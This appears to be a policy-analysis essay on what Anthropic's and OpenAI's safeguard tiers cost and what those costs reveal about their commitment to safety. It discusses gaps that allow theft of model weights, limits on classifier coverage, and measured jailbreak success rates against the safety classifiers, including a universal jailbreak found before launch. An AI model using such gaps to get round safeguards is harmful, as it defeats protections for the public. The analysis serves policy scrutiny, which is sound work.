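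The argument about biology is reasonable for Opus 4. A stolen copy would help amateurs only if the thief used it to help them or passed it on, while a published jailbreak would help everyone at once. The argument gets weaker as models improve, because the same standard has to suffice until a model approaches the next threshold, at which it could substantially help a state's weapons programme. By then a model would be worth much more to a thief, and a single leaked copy could do more harm.

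The exclusion may also weaken protection against outsiders. Criminal groups are still in scope, and they often break in by taking over an employee's account, as a commenter pointed out under a post by Habryka, discussed below. Anthropic kept its two-person approval rule, which makes it harder to reach the weights through one compromised account and applies to the people the footnote excludes. Its non-binding plans from October 2024 also included an insider threat programme and research tools that don't give direct access to the weights. The new footnote therefore probably changed what Anthropic had to prove more than it changed how its engineers worked day to day.

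The timing raises the question of whether Anthropic had met the old standard. The policy covers storing a model as well as releasing it, so the security standard applied as soon as Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the threshold. If it reached that conclusion before 14 May and its controls fell short of version 2.1, it breached the policy unless it had taken interim measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. Public information doesn't establish whether a breach occurred. Anthropic might have had temporary controls that met the old footnote but were too expensive to keep. But if its permanent controls had comfortably met the old wording, it would have had little reason to change it a week before the launch.

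### Do cloud companies' staff count as insiders?

Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its security standard includes corporate espionage teams among the attackers it must protect against. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, Habryka argued that these two facts put the company in breach. He wrote that an espionage team at one of the three companies, with an executive's backing, would have physical access to the machines and could probably extract the weights. But he estimated only about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

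Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections extend to all cloud environments. According to Habryka, he later added that the 14 May change dealt with the concern. A colleague named Holden, apparently Karnofsky, also considered the scenario out of scope because he read "insiders" as including people at partner companies who have authorised access. But he took "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorised to access the weights themselves, while the footnote refers to systems that process the weights. He didn't know why the footnote used that wording, "even after asking around".

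The two readings exclude very different numbers of people. Habryka estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, while he and others he asked had expected 50 to 100. Holden doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies were authorised to access the weights, and said he would push for the next version to be clearer.

The technical risk is also in dispute. A commenter noted that Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff can't read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps. Habryka answered that hardware is much harder to defend against someone with unlimited physical access, and that Anthropic's own paper on the subject recommends precautions that most data centres don't yet take.

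Habryka's complaint was that Anthropic's policy appeared to promise something the company wasn't doing. He didn't call its hosting arrangements reckless, and he had long considered its security commitments unrealistically strict. His complaint is also a good reason to be cautious about the costs, because if Anthropic's own staff disagree with careful readers about whom the standard covers, outsiders can't know how much security the company was paying for.

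### What the first classifiers left out

The capability threshold covers all CBRN weapons, but the classifiers on Opus 4 screened only for biological ones. Anthropic disclosed this in a footnote on launch day and said it was considering extending them to some of the others. It already had a method for at least chemical weapons, which the classifiers in its public jailbreak challenge had covered months earlier.

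One plausible reason to start with biology is that a pathogen can spread from person to person, while a chemical agent can't. But Anthropic withheld the details of its threat models to avoid encouraging misuse, so outsiders can't check how it ranked the dangers. Leaving out chemistry probably saved little computing, because a classifier processes the same text whichever topics it covers. It mainly benefited chemists, whose harmless questions the research classifiers had often blocked.

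Using smaller classifiers in production saved computing, but their size and lower false-positive target might have made the deployed system easier to break than the one in the public challenge. Anthropic reported that 339 people in the challenge got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight, each taking at least 33 hours.

Anthropic's automated tests suggest that the smaller classifiers were no weaker. On a collection of attacks that had worked against an early version, the near-final system let through 1.7%, compared with 6.9% for an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks. It let through 0.3% of another 10,000 prompts, which applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. But these were familiar attacks, and Anthropic could have trained the new system on similar ones. A determined attacker would try something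 new, and the universal jailbreak found in the bounty programme before launch shows that new attacks could still succeed.

### How Anthropic read its own standard

The policy requires safeguards that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability. In its deployment report, Anthropic interpreted this to mean that it must identify the most likely ways AI could help someone get and use a CBRN weapon, and put "significant obstacles" in the way. It rejected readings under which it would have to guard against every path or stop every attack. It argued that those would require extremely restrictive measures with "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits", contrary to the policy's aim of being proportional.

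Few people would insist on perfection, but many standards lie between perfection and significant obstacles. Anthropic could, for instance, have read the policy as requiring classifiers for all four kinds of weapon, or set a maximum time for which a working jailbreak may stay public. One of the policy's criteria is already stricter than "significant obstacles". It calls for tests showing that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" dangerous information.

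Anthropic's reading of the requirements allows for some safeguard failures. The company forecast that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten, or about 37 to 73 days a year. It said it would consider more costly fixes if such jailbreaks turned out to be available much more often.

Whether that is good enough depends on how long an attacker needs. Anthropic expected a weapons project to take weeks or months and require dozens of questions, so someone whose jailbreak stops working after a day would soon be stuck. It provisionally excluded threats that don't need such long contact from its main analysis. But it conceded that a beginner might quickly get a useful plan and then carry it out without AI, so a single day could be enough. Anthropic said its safeguards would reduce this risk too, though it was less sure by how much.

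This reading is defensible as a way to spend a limited budget. But Anthropic published it on the day it took effect, so nobody outside the company could dispute it before Anthropic used it to decide which safeguards Opus 4 needed. The public version of the report also omits the threat models that the argument depends on.

### What OpenAI documented

OpenAI's framework requires a model with High biological capability to have both safeguards against misuse and security controls that meet a High standard. The system card for ChatGPT agent covers misuse at length. It reports that safety training prevented harmful answers to 88% of prompts in one test set and 97% in another.

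Safety training and the reasoning monitor together block more than either does alone. If they failed independently, and the monitor missed 16% of dangerous answers as it did in its own hard test, about 1.9% of the requests in the harder set (12% × 16%) would get past both. At that rate, someone who made 50 attempts would have a more than 60% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The real risk is lower, because a weapon maker needs many good answers and OpenAI might ban the account long before the fiftieth attempt. Still, the defence against a persistent attacker depends heavily on bans, which the attacker can try to get around by opening more accounts.

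Tests by outsiders don't show how hard the final system was to break either. OpenAI fixed many of the weaknesses that testers found, but the published results don't include a comparable test of the repaired version.

Critics found a larger gap on security. The system card describes general security measures in one short paragraph and doesn't state plainly that OpenAI had met its High security standard, referring only to "associated safeguards", which may or may not include security. The standard is also general enough that an outsider would struggle to prove OpenAI had failed to meet it.

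OpenAI could have said whether it met its own security standard, and which attackers the standard was meant to stop, without publishing the details of its defences, which it had good reason to keep private. Anthropic disclosed both, so critics could identify the group of attackers it had left out. OpenAI may have protected its weights just as well, or better. But if its existing security already met the High standard, activating the tier would have added no security costs, and nobody outside the company could tell whether that was the case.

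### Did Anthropic fit the standard to what it had ready?

Critics base their case on a pattern of changes, ending with the insider footnote. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying a release whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for a level. It also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, pointed out that Anthropic released Opus 4 without keeping that promise. By then, Anthropic had described the capabilities that would require ASL-4, but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. In a later comment, Lovely called the insider change the more significant retreat.

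A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that Anthropic has a rigorous process for changing its commitments. The board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish them before they take effect. Anthropic listed the decision to drop the promise about ASL-4 tests in its changelog under 31 March 2025, explaining that keeping it would add needless complexity. So Anthropic disclosed the change, but only 52 days before a launch the promise would have covered.

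In an earlier revision, in October 2024, Anthropic replaced specific ASL-3 safeguards with broader outcomes so that it could adapt as it learned more about the risks. That is sensible in a fast-moving field, but it left more for the company to interpret at launch. The staffing target was also undemanding. Anthropic had said in May 2024 that around 8% of its employees worked in security-related areas, so the 5–10% target allowed the share to fall, and it did.

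Anthropic never claimed that ASL-3 would stop everyone. It wrote in the policy that it thought the safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning, and it had excluded targeted attacks by states well before Opus 4. A narrow classifier also blocks less legitimate research, which benefits users and saves the company money. The table compares the main limits by reason, date of disclosure, and whether Anthropic later closed the gap.

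| Limit | Reason | Disclosed | Closed later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders with access to systems that process weights | Theft by a few employees adds little to the main threats | 14 May, eight days before launch | No sign of it |
| Classifiers for biological weapons only | Fits threat models that Anthropic keeps private | Launch day | Apparently widened by September 2025 |
| Smaller classifiers with a lower false-positive target | Less computing and less disruption for users | Launch day | Better designs in testing by December 2025 |
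| Less assurance against brief but useful help | Weapons projects should need weeks or months of help | Launch day | Unclear |

Of the four limits, only the one on classifier size and false positives lacks a reason based on the threat, though Anthropic published the most reassuring test results for it. The insider exclusion is the only one Anthropic disclosed before launch. It still looks the most like a standard written to match the safeguards that were ready, because Anthropic loosened an existing commitment just before having to meet it.

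The two limits also differ in what happened later. Anthropic improved the classifiers once it had more time, as we would expect if it had limited them because it was short of time. By September it was describing the filters on Sonnet 4.5 as protection against CBRN weapons in general, though that doesn't show how well they covered each kind. The insider exclusion was not a stopgap. Anthropic's notes on policy versions up to May 2026 mention no reversal, and in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective that July, the safety levels appear only in an appendix of notes. Either Anthropic still thinks protection against insiders is unnecessary at this level, or it would still be expensive to provide.

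### What wider requirements might have cost

The extra cost of the classifiers would have been moderate. The earlier estimate for ASL-3 computing was $8 million to $140 million from the launch of Opus 4 to the end of 2025. Doubling the size of the classifiers would have added roughly the same amount again. Extending them to chemical weapons would mostly have blocked more chemists, with little lost revenue.

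Protection against insiders would have taken more staff time. A second engineer might have to inspect every command that touches the weights, which is far more work than approving a request for access. If this took 5% of the time of 1,000 engineers at $500,000 each, it would cost $25 million a year in salaries, and the slower research could cost more than that.

Protection against the cloud companies themselves might have cost the most. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that it may eventually have to keep its weights on airgapped networks, which have no outside connection. If it had allowed Opus 4 and its successors to run only in specially secured data centres, and had lost a tenth of its revenue for lack of capacity, the loss on the earlier assumptions would have been $380 million in sales and $190 million in profit by the end of the year, more than any single item in the high case. If it had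 instead held Opus 4 back for three months to prepare the data centres, and all its later growth had been delayed by the same amount, the lost profit would have been about $750 million.

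## What can a small cost show about willingness to bear a larger one?

In 2025 Anthropic accepted a net cost somewhere between nothing and about $280 million, and OpenAI accepted one that outsiders can't estimate. These costs show that both companies would pay something for a safeguard, but they are weak evidence about how much more either would pay. For example, it is hard to infer from them whether Anthropic would have held Opus 4 back for three months if the delay had cost it about $750 million in profit. The evidence is somewhat stronger because both companies acted early and without proof of danger.

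### From a small cost to a large one

The argument from what a developer did in 2025 to what it will do later has four steps:

1. The developer kept a higher safeguard tier in place, at a cost.
2. A developer keeps a safeguard only if its willingness to pay is at least as high as the cost it expects.
3. So its willingness to pay was at least that high.
4. So it will also accept the much larger cost of a later tier.

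A developer that accepted the cost of its safeguards in 2025 was willing to bear at least that cost, but this doesn't show whether it would bear a larger one for a later tier. Similarly, someone who buys a coffee for $3 might refuse it at $3.50 or still buy it at $10.

A lower limit still rules something out, and a formula shows how much that helps. Let W be the developer's willingness to pay, C the cost it has accepted, and L some larger cost. The probability that it would also accept L is

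P(W ≥ L | W ≥ C) = P(W ≥ L) / P(W ≥ C)

Suppose an observer initially thinks W is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $1 billion. The chance that it covers a $750 million delay is then 25%. If the developer pays $10 million for a safeguard, the chance rises to 25.3%. If it pays $277 million, the high case for Anthropic, the chance rises to about 35%. The developer would have to pay $500 million for the chance to reach 50%. In Anthropic's low case, where the net cost was zero, the observer learns nothing about W.

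A company's willingness to pay for safeguards can also reflect motives other than concern about safety. By launch day, Anthropic could have avoided ASL-3 only by holding Opus 4 back for more testing or breaking its own policy. Perrigo points out that the only outside penalty for breaking the policy would have been possible damage to the company's reputation. For a company that sells itself as the safe choice, that damage might have cost more than the classifiers did, so Anthropic could have made the same decision out of concern for its reputation alone.

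### When does a cost tell developers apart?

Researchers in international relations have studied a similar problem. A government will say that it will keep a promise whether or not it means to, so words alone don't help other governments judge its intentions, but a costly signal might. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down.

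CSET takes four kinds of cost from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) and applies them to AI, including private companies' releases of language models. The last column of the table gives the closest match to each in the 2025 activations.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Closest match in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | Publishing a safety framework |
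| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Building classifiers and security controls |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Running the classifiers, though Anthropic could stop by withdrawing the tier |
| Reducible costs | At once, but its later conduct can win some of the money back | Research on cheaper classifiers, which pays off only while Anthropic uses them |

A cost separates committed developers from uncommitted ones only if the uncommitted ones would refuse to pay it. Call a developer committed if it would accept something as expensive as a three-month delay. Let K be what a tier costs before any commercial gain, B the most that a committed developer would pay for it, and b the most that an uncommitted one would pay. The tier separates them if

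b < K ≤ B

Suppose a reputation for responsibility is worth $50 million to any developer, through contracts and easier hiring, and a committed developer would give up another $800 million to prevent misuse. Committed and uncommitted developers would both activate a tier that costs $30 million. Only the committed one would activate a tier that costs $300 million, and neither would pay $900 million.

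The estimates for Anthropic are too uncertain for outsiders to tell whether ASL-3 was expensive enough to distinguish committed developers from uncommitted ones. In the low case, it cost the company $19 million and brought in $19 million, so a developer interested only in profit would have broken even. In the high case, it cost $277 million and brought in nothing, and an uncommitted developer would probably have refused to adopt it.

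In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) give a reason to distrust even fairly large sunk costs as evidence of intent. They ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A state that planned to attack later would gain even more from looking harmless now than a peaceful state would, so it would bear the same costs and wait. Similarly, a developer that planned to drop its safeguards once they became expensive could use cheap ones to build a good reputation.

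Patell and Guest also describe two ways a signal can go out of date. A state's conduct while other countries constrain it may be a poor guide to its conduct once it is far more powerful, and its intentions can change as leaders leave or change their minds. Both problems apply to AI companies. Anthropic's weekly revenue was about $58 million in late May 2025 and about $1.25 billion at the run rate of more than $65 billion that Axios reported in 2026. The company could afford more by then, but its leaders also had far more to lose from a delay.

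A developer had much less reason to fake commitment in 2025 than a state would in Patell and Guest's scenario. They are pessimistic because a state with overwhelming power could gain enormously by breaking its word, and might leave nobody able to punish it. Dropping the classifiers would have saved Anthropic perhaps 2 cents per dollar of revenue, and the company would still have had to answer to its customers, employees and regulators.

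Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets that a state places in escrow and forfeits if it breaks its commitment. A developer could likewise put $500 million in escrow and lose it if it released a model without the safeguards its framework requires. Anthropic's policy had no such penalty.

### How far should an activation change an observer's mind?

An observer can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much activating the tier changes the probability that a developer is committed. The calculation requires a starting probability and estimates of how often committed and uncommitted developers would activate the tier. All the numbers here are invented.

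Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a developer is committed, and thinks that 95% of committed developers and 80% of uncommitted ones would activate a cheap tier. Out of 200 developers, half of each kind, 95 committed and 80 uncommitted ones would activate it. The probability that a developer that activates the tier is committed is then 95 / (95 + 80), or about 54%, only slightly above the initial 50%.

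Now suppose the tier is expensive, and 70% of committed developers would activate it but only 10% of uncommitted ones. The probability that a developer who activates it is committed is 70 / (70 + 10), or about 88%. Fewer committed developers activate the expensive tier than the cheap one, but activating it is much better evidence of commitment because so few uncommitted developers do.

The table shows the same calculation for a more sceptical observer and a more trusting one, and what each should think if the developer refuses.

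| Starting probability | Activates cheap tier | Refuses cheap tier | Activates costly tier | Refuses costly tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 28% | 8% | 70% | 10% |
| 50% | 54% | 20% | 88% | 25% |
| 75% | 78% | 43% | 95% | 50% |

Refusing to pay for a cheap safeguard tier is much stronger evidence that a developer lacks commitment than paying for it is evidence that the developer is committed. If Anthropic or OpenAI had refused to pay even for biology classifiers, an observer who was 50% confident in that company's commitment should have dropped to 20%.

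Repeating a low-cost act provides less evidence of willingness to bear a larger cost than it might appear to. Anthropic released four models under ASL-3 in 2025. If each release were an independent test, the four together would raise a 50% probability that the company would bear a larger cost to about 67%. But the company had already built the safeguards when it released the last three, so those releases cost it less, and an uncommitted developer would have been even more likely to use the safeguards.

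The result depends mostly on the assumption that 80% of uncommitted developers would have activated the low-cost tier, a figure nobody has measured. If only half would have, the probability of commitment would rise to 66% instead of 54%. Drawing a stronger conclusion from 2025 therefore requires a reason to think that an uncommitted developer would not have activated the tier.

### Does concern still count when costs rise?

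People who treat a cheap safeguard as evidence that a developer will adopt an expensive one usually infer that the developer is concerned about safety and expect this concern to guide its later decisions. Work on costly signals gives reason to doubt that a cheap act shows concern at all, and a theory from environmental sociology gives reason to doubt that even sincere concern leads people to do expensive things.

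*Green and Greenback* (Diekmann and Preisendörfer, 2003) tests the low-cost hypothesis, which predicts that environmental concern affects behavior less as the cost of acting on it rises. People who worry about the climate might recycle more than others but fly just as often. A survey of 2,307 people in Germany supported the hypothesis. If developers behave similarly, concern about safety might decide whether a company pays for classifiers but have little influence on whether it holds back its best model.

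Later tests have had mixed results. In an online experiment with real money, Farjam, Nikolaychuk and Bravo (2019) found that environmental attitudes affected behaviour only when acting on them was cheap. In *When and how pro-environmental attitudes turn into behavior*, Wyss, Knoch and Berger (2022) gave 1,536 people 25 choices each between a cash bonus that came with carbon emissions and no bonus with no emissions. They made the consequences real by buying and retiring emission permits. As the bonus rose, attitudes predicted people's choices less well, but still had a significant effect at the highest bonus.

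Wyss and colleagues also found that attitudes mattered more when the choice affected more emissions. This matters for AI because a later capability threshold raises both the cost of the safeguards and the harm they might prevent. The greater danger could offset some of the effect of the higher cost, at least for a developer that believes the danger is real.

Two other results count against the hypothesis. In *The impact of attitudes and behavioral costs on environmental behavior*, Best and Kneip (2011) studied recycling in Cologne as the city switched from drop-off points to kerbside collection. In their sample of 1,882, attitudes mattered less, if anything, once recycling became easy, though the difference was not statistically significant. The hypothesis predicts that they should have mattered more. *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily*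 describes work by Kaiser and Schultz, who pooled data on 3,338 people and found that the link between attitudes and behaviour did not depend on cost. Their finding holds only for behaviour that is neither almost universal nor extremely rare, so it does not cover a safeguard so cheap that nearly every developer would adopt it.

Some evidence also suggests that committed people stand out most when acting is expensive. In *How Do Vegetarians Make Pro-Environmental Decisions Unrelated to Food Choice?*, Bollen, Knoch and Berger (2026) offered vegetarians and other people choices between money and lower emissions. The vegetarians chose lower emissions more often, especially when that choice was costly, did little good or had an uncertain outcome. People who had long accepted one daily inconvenience also gave up more money in an unrelated setting. This gives some support to predicting a developer's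 conduct from its past, but giving up meat is a bigger and more persistent sacrifice than adopting a cheap safeguard.

What people say about costs may also be more informative than what they say about danger. In *Effort and time costs influence motivational asymmetries in self-benefitting vs pro-environmental decisions* (2025), Todorova, Zhang and colleagues had 74 young adults squeeze a grip device or wait up to 27 seconds to earn money for themselves or for cutting emissions. Participants who did more for the environment also showed more support for climate policies that the questionnaire presented with their drawbacks. Their beliefs about climate change did not significantly predict what they did. By analogy, a chief executive who names a delay the company would accept tells outsiders more than one who says that AI is dangerous, though a study of 74 people is weak evidence for this.

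Most of these studies suggest that concern still has some effect when costs rise, but they disagree about how much that effect weakens. The cash stakes in the experiments were tiny, at most a dollar per choice for most of Wyss and colleagues' participants. Unlike a person, a company also has investors, competitors and many people who share the decision.

### Who decides that a model has reached the threshold?

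Outsiders mostly learn about the safeguards that a developer decides it needs. If it tends to declare a threshold reached when its safeguards are ready, and hesitates when they aren't, its record will make it look more committed than it is.

Suppose a developer has ten models that might have crossed a threshold. Safeguards are ready and cheap for five of them, but would take months to build for the other five. The developer declares the threshold reached in all five cheap cases and one expensive one. Outsiders see six declarations, each followed by the proper safeguards, and conclude that the developer always does what it promised, although it did so in only one of the five expensive cases.

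The 2025 record fits this pattern. Both companies began working on their safeguards before they applied the higher tier, and OpenAI extended the High designation to gpt-5-thinking on weaker evidence once the safeguards existed. The designation would have been the biggest obstacle for gpt-oss, and OpenAI found that gpt-oss did not reach High. But the record also fits honest testing by companies that planned well. OpenAI tested a deliberately more dangerous version of gpt-oss, which a company looking for a convenient answer would not have needed to do.

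Ambiguous evidence gives a developer more room to choose. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial it supported also produced ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models came out before such studies finished.

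Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy that year, argues that expensive commitments make this problem worse. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. He thought this would badly damage the company and do the public little good, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards would be strong enough in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, summarise the problem as an incentive not to declare that thresholds have been reached, which could mislead the public about the risk.

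Karnofsky was defending a change he had pushed for, so he had a reason to stress the faults of the old policy. He also said he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under it. But his admission that the company's risk assessments were under pressure is more believable because it doesn't flatter Anthropic.

Karnofsky's argument implies that outsiders should interpret a declaration according to what it costs the developer. When safeguards are cheap, a developer can easily resolve doubt in favour of caution, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. When caution could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, a declaration is much better evidence of commitment. If the developer makes no declaration, outsiders can't easily tell whether the model is safe or the company didn't want to pay.

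Anthropic's burden of proof limits this freedom, but Anthropic itself decides whether it has met that burden. A developer that makes the declaration can still cut its costs by narrowing what the tier requires, as Anthropic did with the requirements on insiders shortly before launching Opus 4.

### Reasons to infer more

Both companies activated the higher tier despite uncertainty about the risk. Kaplan told Perrigo, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence. An uncommitted developer could have used the same uncertainty to put off the expense, and few outsiders could have proved it wrong. This is a reason to think that fewer than 80% of uncommitted developers would have activated the tier, which would make activation stronger evidence of commitment. The argument is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic, whose policy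 didn't allow uncertainty as an excuse.

Both companies also started paying before they knew the final cost, and willingness to pay depends on what a company expects when it decides. When Anthropic started preparing, the latest public estimate of the classifiers' compute overhead was 23.7%, from its own researchers. If Anthropic had expected that overhead to last through the rest of 2025, it would have expected the classifiers to cost $95 million to $332 million, using the earlier assumptions about what it spent on running ASL-3 models. The estimate of what it actually spent is much lower, at $8 million to $140 million. But Anthropic's engineers probably expected the overhead to fall, and the company could have scaled the classifiers back if it hadn't.

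Early spending can also make later safeguards cheaper. A developer that is no more committed than before might therefore accept the next tier because its cost has fallen to what the developer is willing to pay. Anthropic can retrain its classifiers for new subjects and reuse its methods for vetting customers and limiting outbound data. After 2025 it was therefore more likely than a company starting from nothing to add another set of classifiers.

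The savings will be smaller where a higher tier requires something different. Anthropic wrote that it had met the ASL-3 standard "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", and that this might not remain true at higher levels. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, a problem that better biology classifiers do not solve. The report found that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers is not currently possible and will probably require help from the national security community.

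Anthropic also argues that its policy changed how the company behaves. The policy acted as an "internal forcing function" by making safeguards a requirement for launching and training models and by showing a growing staff how important they were, according to Anthropic, which also credits it with the development of increasingly accurate classifiers. If this is right, the policy made the company more willing to put resources into safeguards, because a team that neglected them could hold up a launch or embarrass its leaders.

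Karnofsky gives a plausible account of how this worked. Running the classifiers required cooperation from departments with different managers and priorities. They had to build the classifiers into the product, handle customers' complaints and requests for exemptions, and make sure that partners hosting the models ran the same protections. He thinks the pressure came mostly from everyone knowing that the company had publicly set a goal and that its leaders supported it, and less from the possibility of a pause.

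This supports predictions about similar costs, such as more classifiers or more security staff, but it is much weaker evidence about a long delay. Karnofsky found that Anthropic's work on ASL-4 lacked the urgency of its work on ASL-3 because the ASL-4 goals were daunting and abstract. Staff could try ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security step by step and hope that they wouldn't have to meet the standard soon. So the internal pressure that helped Anthropic bear a moderate cost weakened as the expected cost grew.

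### The exit if rivals had weaker safeguards

Both frameworks allowed the developer to weaken its safeguards in response to its competitors. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. According to Williams and Freund, the second version broadened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It promised that it would then invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate.

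OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar clause. If OpenAI can confirm that another developer has a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, it may adjust its requirements in that area. It must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

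These clauses are the closest either company came to stating an upper limit on what it would pay. They give no sum, but they allow the limit to fall when competitors don't bear a similar cost. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments under the old policy were conditional in principle, including the commitment to pause that it dropped in 2026.

There is a safety argument for such a clause. If people can get the same dangerous help from another company's model, blocking it on Claude or ChatGPT prevents less harm, so a developer that cares only about preventing harm should spend less on blocking it. But the clause is also useful to a developer that just doesn't want to fall behind its competitors, and outsiders would struggle to tell which motive led a developer to use it.

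Anthropic ran its ASL-3 classifiers in 2025 even though some competitors had none, and it did not use the exception. This is slight evidence that it would bear a larger cost, but the exception may not have been open to it, because it applied only if a competitor's model was at or near the threshold, and Anthropic wasn't sure that even its own model was. Using it would also have meant publicly abandoning a safeguard against biological weapons to save perhaps 2% of revenue. The exception is much more tempting when the alternative is to hold back a model for months while a competitor sells one.

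## Did developers accept larger costs at later thresholds?

Anthropic and OpenAI both bore larger costs in 2026 than in 2025. Anthropic kept its most capable model off general sale for about two months, and OpenAI stopped some training and shelved a release. But some of these costs followed incidents or a government order, so they are weaker evidence of what either company would accept voluntarily. Anthropic also withdrew its promise to pause at the start of the year.

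### The end of the pause commitment

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. The old policy implied that the company would stop developing and releasing models if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable, and the new one drops that language. Anthropic still promises to keep at least ASL-3 protections on models past its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It now lists harder measures, such as protecting model weights against states, as recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors lacked similar ones, but now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead.

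Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It had also expected governments to be helping by the time models reached the higher thresholds, but found that government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The company could have defined the higher tiers to be easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the purpose of its own policy. Another argument for the change was Karnofsky's worry that expensive commitments discourage a company from declaring thresholds.

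In place of the promise, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals on which it grades itself. Williams and Freund think this is better than retaining a promise the company wouldn't follow. But they doubt that admitting to unacceptable risk in a report would cause as much alarm as a pause, and they point out that Anthropic could have made other firm promises without giving up much, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

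Other critics were harsher. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on. The old exception covered only thresholds that a competitor had reached or was about to reach, but Anthropic may now cross a threshold first. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He also cites Habryka, who recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people should still hold the company to account for breaking its promise.

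The revision is the closest Anthropic has come to stating a limit on how much it will give up for safeguards. Anthropic won't promise to fall behind for the sake of safeguards that its competitors don't have. This means no one can rely on it to pause indefinitely, but it leaves open what Anthropic would do if safety required a delay of weeks or months. thezvi said he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at a real sacrifice.

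### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced such a choice within weeks. In April it had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected organisations that protect important computer systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a wider release. But on 9 June it released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with similar abilities and much stronger filters.

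Anthropic's revenue was more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $880 million a week. If a general release in April would have raised sales by 20%, as in the earlier example for Opus 4, and half of the extra revenue would have been profit, withholding the model for nine weeks cost Anthropic about $800 million. On the same assumptions, holding Opus 4 back for three months at the 2025 run rate of $3 billion would have cost about $75 million. The earlier estimate for that delay was $750 million because it assumed that all of Anthropic's later growth would also have come three months late.

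The true cost was probably lower. Anthropic was short of computing capacity that spring, and a company that can't serve all its existing customers loses little by not offering them another model. Competitors may also have been less of a threat. When Anthropic released the successor, Mythos 5, it claimed that no other model was as effective at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and a developer with such a lead can wait a few weeks without losing it. A serious cyberattack carried out with Mythos could also have cost the company a great deal, so it had a financial reason to be careful.

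Still, Anthropic's policy did not require it to hold the model back. The company had just dropped the pause commitment, and Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 also removed the policy's references to cyber operations. Anthropic therefore had more choice under its policy than it had over ASL-3 in May 2025.

### Fable 5's biology filters

Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other subjects. When one flags a request, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The 2025 classifiers had targeted a narrow set of questions about weapons, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

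Anthropic was also more certain of the danger than it had been in 2025, when it could not rule out that Opus 4 crossed the threshold. It said its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help that was not available elsewhere.

Anthropic said it could have held Fable 5 back until it had more precise filters, which would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Blocking biology with a broad filter was almost certainly cheaper. For example, if a delay puts 20% of sales at risk and a broad filter puts 1% at risk, the filter costs a twentieth as much per week. Anthropic therefore accepted more lost sales and more annoyed users to avoid a delay, as its earlier policy on interim measures suggested it would.

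In the month before launch, Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the cybersecurity safeguards by transferring people from other teams. This presumably hurt the projects they left, though the company gave no figure for it.

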